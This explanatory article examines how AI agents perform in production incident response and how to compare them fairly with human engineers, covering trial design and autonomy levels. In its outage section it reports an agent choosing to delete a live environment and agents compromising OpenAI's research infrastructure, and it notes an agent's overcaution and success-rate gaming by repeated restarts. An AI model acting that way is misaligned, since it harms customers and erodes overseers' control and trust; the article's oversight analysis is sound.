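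Recognising that it is being tested could raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that knows it is in a benchmark can infer that something is broken and that a repair exists. An on-call engineer can't assume either, since an alert may be false and some faults have no quick fix. But suspecting a test can also make an agent too cautious, as it did for Claude Fable 5.2 in the vending-machine test. People in a study also know they are being tested, so the comparison is unfair only if that knowledge changes their behaviour more or less than the agent's.

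## What do companies that use these agents in production report?

Companies report that agents collect evidence and suggest a cause within minutes, at any hour, while people still make most decisions about repairs. Few companies publish how often the suggested cause is right. Most accounts come from employees of companies that sell the agent or the model, so their reports of failures are often more informative than their reports of successes. The best evidence that AI shortens incidents is an A/B test at Google, in which giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate by 10%.

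### Good at reading logs, worse at finding causes

Anthropic's reliability engineers have unlimited use of the company's own models, but they still take turns on call. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie says that Claude can't do their job and that the team is hiring more people. This testimony is fairly credible because an Anthropic employee has little reason to understate what Claude can do. But it concerns models from early 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

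Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds, it found an error in the code that processes images. It then read the failing requests and found that each contained 22 images and that they came from about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and not called the account abuse team.

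Claude did much worse on a failure that happens quite often in the same systems. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every new word. When the cache breaks, the servers have to redo that work, and the number of processing requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Whenever Palcuie asked about a graph of this increase, Claude answered that demand had increased and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixes this case, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others. Agents made similar mistakes on recorded data, often blaming the component with the most obvious symptoms.

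Another team at Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder when the system that builds and tests the company's code fails. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes a case where 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns a piece of code on or off) that someone had turned on that morning. A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

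This agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes. Malhotra admits that Claude isn't always right the first time but doesn't say how often it is wrong, so the 14-minute figure measures the speed of the analysis but not its accuracy. The article also promotes Claude Tag, the product behind the agent. Mistakes probably do less harm here than in Palcuie's work, because a broken build system mainly delays Anthropic's own engineers.

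### What can one fast diagnosis show?

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), Amazon's Kiro team describes one night's incident in detail. The team runs the service that connects Kiro, a coding tool Amazon sells, to AI models. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling midway. An agent running on Kiro posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and typed a one-sentence decision.

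The diagnosis left two possible causes, a production bug and capacity scaling. These may need different repairs, so someone still had work to do after the agent's measured time ended. Somarouthu adds that a human investigation would not have started at that hour, but an on-call engineer would normally get up for a serious alarm. The agent's time would be easier to judge if compared with how long engineers took on similar alarms.

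A program watches the ticket queue and starts one agent per ticket. The agent gets an index of 107 written playbooks and opens only the one that fits, because loading all of them would fill its context. When a judgment is unclear, the system queries models from three providers, and if their answers differ, the agent gathers more evidence. On another alarm, which looked like a shortage of capacity for a whole model, the agent matched every error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

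Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the rest are writes. The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and an engineer decides whether to escalate a problem or repair it. The agent can also draft new playbooks, which engineers review. The read-only access provides more protection than the low share of writes, because a single write with the wrong permissions could delete a database.

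The team also had a problem with the agent's memory, which stores each correction from an engineer and gives it to every later session. Somarouthu reports that the pipeline for capturing these lessons once accepted any pending text. A false lesson could mislead many investigations before anyone noticed.

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) compares an agent with people on the same incident. A new database query worked in testing but used up the production database's connections. The company's AI assistant named the source of the query as the likely cause after eight minutes. The on-call engineers, investigating separately, took 28 minutes. The author works for the company that sells the assistant and had written the faulty change, using AI to generate the query.

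One case like this shows that the assistant can reach a correct diagnosis faster than a team of engineers. It doesn't show how often that happens, because companies choose which incidents to write about. Suppose that in each incident, an agent has a one-in-eight chance of being at least 3.5 times as fast as the engineers, and the engineers have the same chance of being at least 3.5 times as fast as the agent. Neither has an advantage overall, but after 20 incidents, the company has a 93% chance of having at least one to write about in which the agent was that much faster (1 − (7/8)^20).

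The 20-minute lead is also less useful than it seems if nobody can tell at minute eight that the assistant is right. Its report gave a confidence of 0.91. An engineer who had seen 100 such reports, about 90 of them correct, might act on the next one immediately. Without that record, an engineer would have to check the diagnosis first, which would use up part of the lead.

People's impressions of the time they save are not much better evidence. *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026) quotes John Allspaw of Adaptive Capacity Labs, who cites METR's 2025 study of software developers. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. The tools in that study are now old, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the difference between what developers believed and what was measured is still a good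 reason to time the work.

### Why average repair time is a poor measure

Many companies time their incidents and usually report the average time to repair. Krafton, the publisher of the video game PUBG, cut its average from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes. TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, which covers a June 2026 conference, reports that Krafton's average time to detect an incident also fell, from 8.8 to 1.6 minutes. The company had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in about the first five months of 2026.

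Krafton's engineers use coding agents to search for root causes and draft postmortems. But Junghun Kim, the engineer who presented the figures, credited the company's response platform, which includes records of who owns which code, rules for rating severity, and guardrails, and "not some sort of AI magic". Krafton doesn't let AI take critical actions during an incident, because Kim thinks it can still make wrong judgments. Kim spoke at an event run by Datadog, which sells AI agents for this work, so the remark went against the host's interest, but it also credited the work of Krafton's own engineers.

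A fivefold drop is too large to be chance. But the average can't show how much of the drop AI caused, and smaller changes are very hard to interpret.

Repair times are heavily skewed, with many short incidents and a few extremely long ones. Krafton's 24 incidents in 2026 lasted about 247 minutes in total. One more four-hour incident would have raised the average from 10.3 to 19.5 minutes.

Most companies also have too few incidents to average out this variation. Suppose the standard deviation of repair times is 1.5 times their mean, and a new tool shortens every incident by 10%. If a company compares 50 incidents before the change with 50 after it, the standard error of the difference is about 28% of the original mean, nearly three times the improvement. The mean repair time would go up in roughly 36% of such comparisons, and the company might abandon a tool that works.

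Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, reached a similar conclusion in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021) by running simulations on real incident records. The average repair time often seemed to get worse even when a simulated improvement shortened every incident. The VOID, a public database of incident reports, shows the same skew across thousands of incidents, and the VOID's own reports also advise against relying on the average.

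Under the assumptions above, a company would need about 3,200 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. Google is one of the few companies with enough. Papapanagiotou and colleagues A/B tested a tool there that gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and some steps to check it. The tool reduced the mean time to mitigate by 10%. This effect is much smaller than Grafana's 71%, but the result is more convincing than the accounts from single incidents because it also includes incidents where the suggested cause was wrong.

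Google reports a larger reduction, about 44%, for dashboards that collect the relevant evidence automatically. That figure covers only incidents that the dashboards support, which are probably the more familiar ones. The teams that built these tools wrote the paper.

An average also gives every incident the same weight, whatever its severity. At the online shop, ten minutes without checkout would count the same as ten minutes without order tracking. Preventing incidents can even raise the average. Suppose a company has 80 incidents of five minutes and 20 of an hour, an average of 16 minutes. If it prevents all the short ones, customers are better off, but the average rises to 60 minutes.

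### How often do agents finish real work at OpenAI?

OpenAI has published how often its agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. It reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, the figure quoted earlier. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing inference and serving software, which runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article about the same report by the Russian outlet iXBT, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

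Monitoring a training run is the closest of these tasks to an on-call shift, so the 79% is encouraging. But the agent only has to watch the run and report problems, not repair them. The gap between 79% and 25% may reflect the tasks' length as well as their type, since monitoring might take a person only a few minutes of work.

In its September report, OpenAI explains that the hours are estimates of how long a person would need for each task. OpenAI did not time people doing the tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI has since updated its method, so some details may differ for the November figures.

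Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 20 have uncertain outcomes, and the agents succeed at 46% of the other 80. The true success rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all 20 failed, to 57%, if all 20 succeeded.

In the September analysis, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention from a person. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can still need substantial correction.

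The rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect a change in the tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have delegated different work as the models improved. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, but the rise would understate the improvement if they delegated harder tasks. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which suggests that the second effect is present.

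Some evidence suggests that these agents help with operational problems. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Questions in one of the main support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. Researchers now seem to get many of their answers from agents, but these declines don't show how many of those answers are right.

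### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures like these to argue that time horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

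The strongest reply is that OpenAI and METR may be estimating human hours for different kinds of workers. METR times skilled people who don't know the project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold, which equals about six months of progress at METR's current rate. Naam correctly responds that a factor of ten still doesn't close the gap. However, the 33-fold figure compares OpenAI's data with a projection from general benchmark scores rather than with time horizons that METR measured directly.

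The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
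| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The horizon at a 50% success rate more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the horizon at 80% hardly changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But the results agree with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly, and they suggest that this is because agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

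A change in the tasks could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI's figures can't rule this out. If researchers now delegate vaguer or more unusual short tasks than they did in March, the 80% horizon would stay low even as agents improved.

Naam's argument is therefore strong on how well agents perform and weaker on how that is changing. An engineering team should expect an agent to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take minutes, not hours, unless the team has measured better results on its own work.

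### Outages that agents caused

Agents have also caused failures. In December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to examine their cloud costs had an outage of about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the Kiro coding agent make changes to the system, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment.

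Amazon blamed user error. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. This explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Most engineers with the same permissions would hesitate to do that to a service in use. An agent with the read-only accounts that Somarouthu describes could not have deleted the environment.

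OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026, although it involved research agents, not on-call agents. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Two weeks is a very long outage by the standards of incident response, but most of it was a deliberate precaution.

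AI can also increase the number of incidents by writing more code. A model wrote the query that brought down Grafana's database, and the query had passed automated tests and human review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that some organisations aim for up to four times as many code changes. If incidents also rose fourfold, total outage time would more than double even with a 44% cut in average repair time (4 × 0.56 = 2.24), but a company that reported only its average repair time would appear to have improved.

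### How much authority do companies give their agents?

Beth Adele Long, also of Adaptive Capacity Labs, thinks agents should have only read access during incidents, because any write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. Incidents are already confusing, and responders shouldn't have to undo a strange decision that an agent carried out in seconds.

Long adds that even advice can do harm, because bad AI predictions hurt people's performance much more than good ones help. Suppose that, with Palcuie's broken cache, a correct suggestion saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 30 minutes because the engineer adds servers before checking the cache. The agent would then have to be right more than 75% of the time to save time on average.

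Checking the suggestions takes time as well. Engineers know which colleagues to trust, and a colleague's remark is usually short. Long finds that a lengthy AI-written answer takes more effort to evaluate, especially because AI tends to sound confident when it is wrong. Uptime Labs, which published the interview, sells a platform for building incident-response skills, so it benefits when companies keep investing in people.

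Google's engineers believe that they can make some write access safe. They define five levels of autonomy:

| Level | The agent | A person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | has no part in the response | investigates and acts |
| 1 | investigates and suggests a cause | approves and carries out every action |
| 2 | also carries out approved changes | approves each plan |
| 3 | acts alone in specific, well-defined situations | handles new kinds of incident |
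| 4 | plans and adjusts a series of actions until the system is stable | isn't needed during the incident |

Google's main agent works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. To move up to level 3, an agent must repeatedly and exactly match repairs that human experts have verified. For example, "roll back" doesn't count unless the agent also names the right program and version. The agent can't run its own scripts on the live system. It sends each request to a separate program that does a trial run, checks for other actions in progress and enforces limits. Engineers can stop all agents at once with an emergency control.

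Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this agent has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't say how many it resolved or made worse. Google's design partly addresses Long's objection, because a tool that can only move a limited amount of traffic is less dangerous than a command line. The design doesn't help with incidents that need an action outside the approved list, which are often the worst ones.

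The agents at Kiro and Grafana are close to level 1. Anthropic's build-system team goes further, but only for releasing new code. Malhotra created a separate agent that gradually releases new code to more traffic and reduces the release if problems appear. This agent uses Malhotra's own permissions, whereas Google requires agents to have their own identities with only the access they need. The AWS outage is a good argument for Google's rule, since an agent that borrows an engineer's permissions can do anything the engineer can. But turning down a feature flag is easy to reverse, and a mistake affects only the code behind that flag.

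Some vendors want agents to lead the whole response. In December 2026, NeuBird introduced a product that makes its agent the incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, as saying it can build and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", with the customer's approvals. No person could review a patch that quickly, so the approval would have to be automatic. Ramakrishnan gave no measured results.

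### Are engineers losing the skills to take over?

All of these arrangements except level 4 depend on a person who can step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial plants automate the parts of a job they know how to and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare emergencies. She added that emergencies require more skill than routine work, but an operator who seldom does the job by hand loses the skill to do it.

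Palcuie has the same worry about incident response. Junior engineers learn on the easy incidents, which agents will probably take over first, so they may have little experience to draw on when the model can't fix a failure. Palcuie expects a newcomer to believe Claude when it mistakes a broken cache for a shortage of servers, while an engineer who has been through that outage before knows to check the cache. Eric Swanson, a reliability engineer at MagicSchool AI, similarly fears that engineers who leave their logging to AI will think less sharply, he told TechTarget.

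Agents may also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Palcuie points out that engineers who get woken by a fault tend to fix its cause so that it doesn't wake them again. If an agent restarts the same service every night without waking anyone, the cause may never get fixed. Each restart would then raise the agent's success rate, although the service is no more reliable.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of modern systems. They want engineers to design safety limits and evaluate agents instead. Agents can also make up for a lack of experience. One of Palcuie's colleagues, who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training, used Claude Code to find the exact line that caused a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

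These are opinions and anecdotes, and none of these engineers measured whether skills have declined. If skills do decline, comparisons between people and agents will become harder to interpret. Suppose engineers who respond to incidents every week take 40 minutes to repair a certain fault, and an agent takes 50. Two years later, the agent still takes 50 minutes, but the engineers are out of practice and take 60. The agent now appears better than the engineers, although it hasn't improved.

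Google's safety checks depend on human skill too. Much of the data on verified repairs comes from on-call engineers, who accept, change or reject the system's description of the repair after an incident. Engineers who have rarely made such repairs themselves may be more likely to accept a wrong description, and Google would then train and test its agents on it.

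## How should a fair comparison with human responders be run?

The right design depends on what the company is deciding. If it is considering letting an agent handle some incidents alone, it needs to know how well the agent and an engineer each do without the other. It needs a different comparison to decide whether engineers should have the agent as an assistant, and another to decide whether the agent should try first and hand over its failures.

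| Question | Design | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do better than a person? | Both work separately on the same rebuilt incidents | Which incidents the agent may handle alone |
| Does the agent help people? | Chance decides whether the engineer may use the agent | Whether to give engineers the agent |
| Should the agent try first? | Chance decides whether the agent or an engineer gets the alert, and the clock runs until service is back | Whether to page someone at once |

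The answers can differ, as a trial of Microsoft's agent for sorting suspicious emails shows. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it, so Bono could separate the value of the order from the value of the explanations.

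The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Neither a test of the agent alone nor a trial with only correct verdicts could have revealed this effect.

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure belongs to the third question, because it is based on the assumption that the agent closes every email it labels harmless and analysts see only the rest. Much of the gain comes from opening fewer emails. Only about 12% were malicious, so an analyst who sees only those opens about one email in eight. With a less accurate agent and 20% malicious emails, the factor falls to 3.1.

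Bono calculated these figures by combining the analysts' results on some emails with the agent's on the others. That is reasonable for emails, which don't change when an agent sorts them. It wouldn't work for incidents, because a failed agent may have restarted or deleted something before the engineer takes over. A company should therefore test the handover directly. It can give some engineers the system as the agent left it, along with the agent's notes, and others the original failure. The difference in their repair times is an estimate of D, the extra minutes per failure in the earlier formula for trying the agent first. D can be negative if the notes save more time than the damage adds.

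### Why chance should decide who gets the agent

Many companies introduce an agent and watch their repair times. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, did this with a team at Amazon Web Services. For 17 weeks, an agent commented on every new ticket, 232 in total, with no comparison group. The average time to resolve an alarm ticket fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 days in the eighth. Ending the study there would have made the agent look like a great success, but the weekly average climbed back to 8.8 days in the second phase, which added a review of the runbooks after each incident. The average over all alarm tickets was 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that an uncontrolled study would have to run for much longer to measure the effect on repair times.

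Studying more incidents reduces the noise but doesn't make incidents handled with an agent comparable to those handled without one. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta and leaves repairs to people. Where service owners had written diagnostic procedures for it, incidents with the agent took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. The 95% interval, from 46% to 58%, is narrow because the study covers thousands of incidents, but it accounts only for chance. Ghosh and colleagues warn that differences in staffing, the mix of incidents or monitoring may explain part of the gap. Where nobody had written such procedures, the reduction was between zero and 10%. The procedures may well be what makes the agent useful, but teams that write them may also be improving in other ways.

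Random assignment deals with this problem, and METR's two trials with software developers show its strength and how it can fail. In the first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real issues in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each issue, but only after they had described it and forecast how long it would take. Otherwise, developers who knew they could use AI might have split the work into smaller tasks or picked different ones. Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, as mentioned earlier. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

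That result describes tools from early 2025. In a second trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR considers the true speedup probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

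Missing tasks can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length. The average saving is 18.5%, but if developers hold back those 30 tasks, even a perfectly run trial will measure only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, reports a 20% speedup under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

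Incidents are easier to randomise in one respect, because nobody chooses which ones to submit, and a program can assign each one at random when its alert fires. They are also easier to time. Some developers in METR's study worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours per task hard to interpret, but an outage has a start and an end whatever the engineer is doing.

Getting people to follow the random assignment will still be a problem. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI, and an engineer facing a bad outage may well use the agent even if the incident was assigned to be handled without it. The company should allow this for its customers' sake, but count the incident in its original group. Otherwise the worst outages will move into the agent's group and make the agent look harmful.

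Assigning whole weeks on call provides much less information than assigning each incident separately at random. Weeks differ a lot, as the Amazon team's averages show, so 20 incidents from one week are much less informative than 20 that were randomized separately. METR sees a similar drawback in assigning whole developers instead of tasks. Assigning weeks would be simpler, though, since an engineer would either have the agent all week or not at all.

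### Who should the people be, and what should they get?

Researchers need to test people as carefully as they test the agent. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) mentions a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on a single human annotator. It recommends that researchers recruit enough people with the relevant expertise, pay them fairly, try the test on a few of them first, and report how much their results vary. Members of the research team shouldn't take part, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task.

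*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, developers should publish how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. These details would make the 93.4% that database administrators scored on DBA-Bench much easier to interpret.

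The choice of human responders depends on the purpose of the comparison. For incident response, they should be the people who would otherwise be paged, because most adults have never looked at a server log. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which may suit a test of general ability.

The same framework recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. For incidents, it matters more that both get the same information than that they see the same screen. An engineer reads a graph faster than a table of numbers, while an agent may do better with the table, so each should get the data in the form it would normally use.

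Researchers also have to decide how to handle fatigue. Cowley and colleagues advise removing needless causes of fatigue unless it is part of what is being studied, as it often is for an on-call rota. If the company is deciding who should respond at 3 a.m., a test on rested engineers in the afternoon will underestimate the agent's advantage, so some sessions should begin by waking the engineer.

Participants' pay should reflect how much harm their mistakes would do. In Bono's study, analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. In a test of incident response, engineers could earn most of their bonus for a lasting repair, a little for speed, and nothing if they deleted data.

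### A worked protocol

Suppose a company had 1,200 incidents last year and wants to know which ones an agent could handle alone. It first groups them by severity and type, then draws a random sample from each group. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google samples incidents this way to choose which ones its experts should check by hand.

The sample should include a larger share of rare incident types than occurs in practice. The agent in the earlier example resolves 90% of routine incidents and 30% of novel ones, at a company where 15% of incidents are novel. A proportional sample of 150 would contain only about 22 novel incidents, giving a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points for that group. Sampling 75 incidents of each type reduces this to about ±10 points. The company can then weight the results by its real mix of incidents to estimate the overall success rate, with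 a margin of error of about ±6 points instead of ±5.

Engineers who won't take part in the test then rebuild each incident on a copy of the company's systems. They confirm that the known repair passes and that doing nothing fails. Some incidents will be impossible to rebuild, and the company should publish how many it dropped from each group. If most of the dropped incidents were failures that spread across several services, the results don't apply to such failures.

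The runbooks, old postmortems and lists of changes should be as they were just before the incident. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a postmortem mixes what responders could observe at the time with what they worked out later, so an agent that finds it may read the answer. In their controlled tests, they withheld the reviewed outcome, the discussion of the incident and any earlier analysis by an agent. People can remember answers too, so nobody should be given an incident they helped to resolve.

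Each of the 150 incidents goes to the agent, to an engineer who owns the affected service and to an engineer who is new to it. The difference between the owners' and newcomers' results shows how much familiarity with a service helps at this company. If each person handles ten incidents in random order, the company needs 15 owners and 15 newcomers, and a limit of one hour per incident keeps their combined time to at most 300 hours. Three owners and three newcomers with 50 incidents each would require the same maximum hours, but the results would depend mostly on those six people's individual abilities.

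All three get the same tools, permissions and time limit, and the clock starts at the alert. A run with no repair by the time limit counts as unresolved. Afterwards, a program checks the service under fresh traffic and again after a restart or a repeat of the trigger.

Reviewers should judge any harm without knowing whether a person or an agent did the work. They should see the final state of the system and a plain list of the changes rather than a full transcript, because its wording and timing would reveal the agent.

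The reviewers should also judge some repairs that the company already knows to be good. In a METR study of AI-written code, maintainers of three software projects judged contributions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had already accepted, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. If reviewers approve 51% of an agent's repairs and 68% of known good ones, the agent reaches 75% of the human standard. Without the known good repairs, the company might blame the agent for all the rejections.

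The company should publish resolution, durability and harm separately, so that a good average can't hide rare damage.

### How many incidents are enough?

To tell a success rate of 60% from one of 75%, a company needs about 150 independent incidents for each side. This assumes that it wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For success rates p and q, the usual approximation is

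n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or 149. Smaller differences quickly become expensive. Telling 60% from 67.5% takes about 640 incidents per side. With 20 per side, the number of tasks in Incident-Arena, the agent and the engineers would have to differ by roughly 35 points.

Testing the agent and the engineers on the same incidents reduces the number that must be rebuilt. Two separate samples of 150 would require 300 incidents, while a paired test needs about 155 even if the agent's successes are unrelated to the engineers'. They are usually related, because some incidents are hard for everyone. Suppose both succeed on 55% of incidents, both fail on 20%, only the engineers succeed on 20%, and only the agent succeeds on 5%. The success rates are still 75% for the engineers and 60% for the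 agent, but about 85 incidents are now enough. This is because only the incidents with different outcomes help show which side is better, and having fewer of them for the same gap in success rates reduces the noise. Since nobody knows the overlap in advance, about 150 incidents is a safe number.

Ghosh and colleagues used pairing to measure what their harness, Diviner, adds to a model. They gave the same incidents to Claude on its own and to Claude inside Diviner, then calculated the difference for each incident. The harness raised the average score for finding the exact root cause by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 20) and cut the average running time by 52%. This is stronger evidence than the separate 52% reduction in mitigation time, but it concerns diagnosis of past incidents, not how soon service returned.

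Repeated runs of a few incidents add little information. If half of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between incidents, 15 runs on each of ten incidents give only about as much information as 19 independent runs.

Even 150 incidents are too few to rule out rare harm. If the agent does no serious damage in any of them, its true rate of serious damage could still be about 2%, which is roughly ten damaging failures a year at a company with ten incidents a week.

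### Running an agent in the shadow of real incidents

A company can also let the agent investigate real incidents without acting on them, which is called shadow running. The agent starts from the same alert as the engineer on call and records its diagnosis and proposed repair, which the engineer doesn't see. Grafana's comparison was close to a shadow run, but it covered only one incident.

Doctors use the same method, which they call a "silent trial", and one such trial revealed a failure that earlier testing had missed. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, the model's AUC was 0.90. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who needs surgery above one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.50.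 On new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The clinicians never saw these predictions, so the model's errors didn't affect anyone's treatment.

The new patients were younger on average, but the main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to about 0.85. An incident-response agent could fail in the same way if a team changes its log format, and a test on last year's incidents wouldn't reveal the problem.

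Shadow running tests the agent on the company's current mix of incidents, including false alarms, missing data and failures that nobody could recreate. It also shows whether the agent's answer would arrive in time. Ghosh and colleagues found that starting Diviner on early alerts, before an incident officially opened, made its output available about half an hour sooner in the median case. They note that this figure measures only when the output was available.

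Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can overload monitoring systems built for people, who send far fewer queries. Even a shadow agent that only reads data therefore needs a strict query limit, or it could slow down the engineer during an outage.

The engineer's work also affects what the agent sees. In the shop's incident, the engineer rolls the change back at 14:21. An agent still investigating at 14:25 would find that rollback in the list of changes and could easily name the right cause. A fair score counts only what the agent wrote before the engineer's first action, and the agent shouldn't be able to read the engineers' chat.

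The most serious limitation of a shadow run is that it can't show whether an untried repair would have worked. Suppose an agent shadows 200 incidents that engineers resolved. It proposes the same repair as the engineer in 120 of them and a different one in the other 80. Some of those 80 repairs might have worked, perhaps faster than the engineer's, and others might have made the outage worse. The agent's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the shadow run cannot narrow that range.

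The company can narrow it by recreating 40 of the 80 incidents, chosen at random, and carrying out the agent's repairs. If the repairs work in ten of the 40, the estimate is 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%.

Shadow running also can't show whether the agent's advice would help engineers do better, since they never see it. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running machine-learning models inside hospital record systems, treats a silent trial as a check before the final test, which measures how the model affects outcomes once people use it. An on-call team can run that final test by showing engineers the agent's diagnosis in a random half of incidents and comparing how long outages last with and without it.
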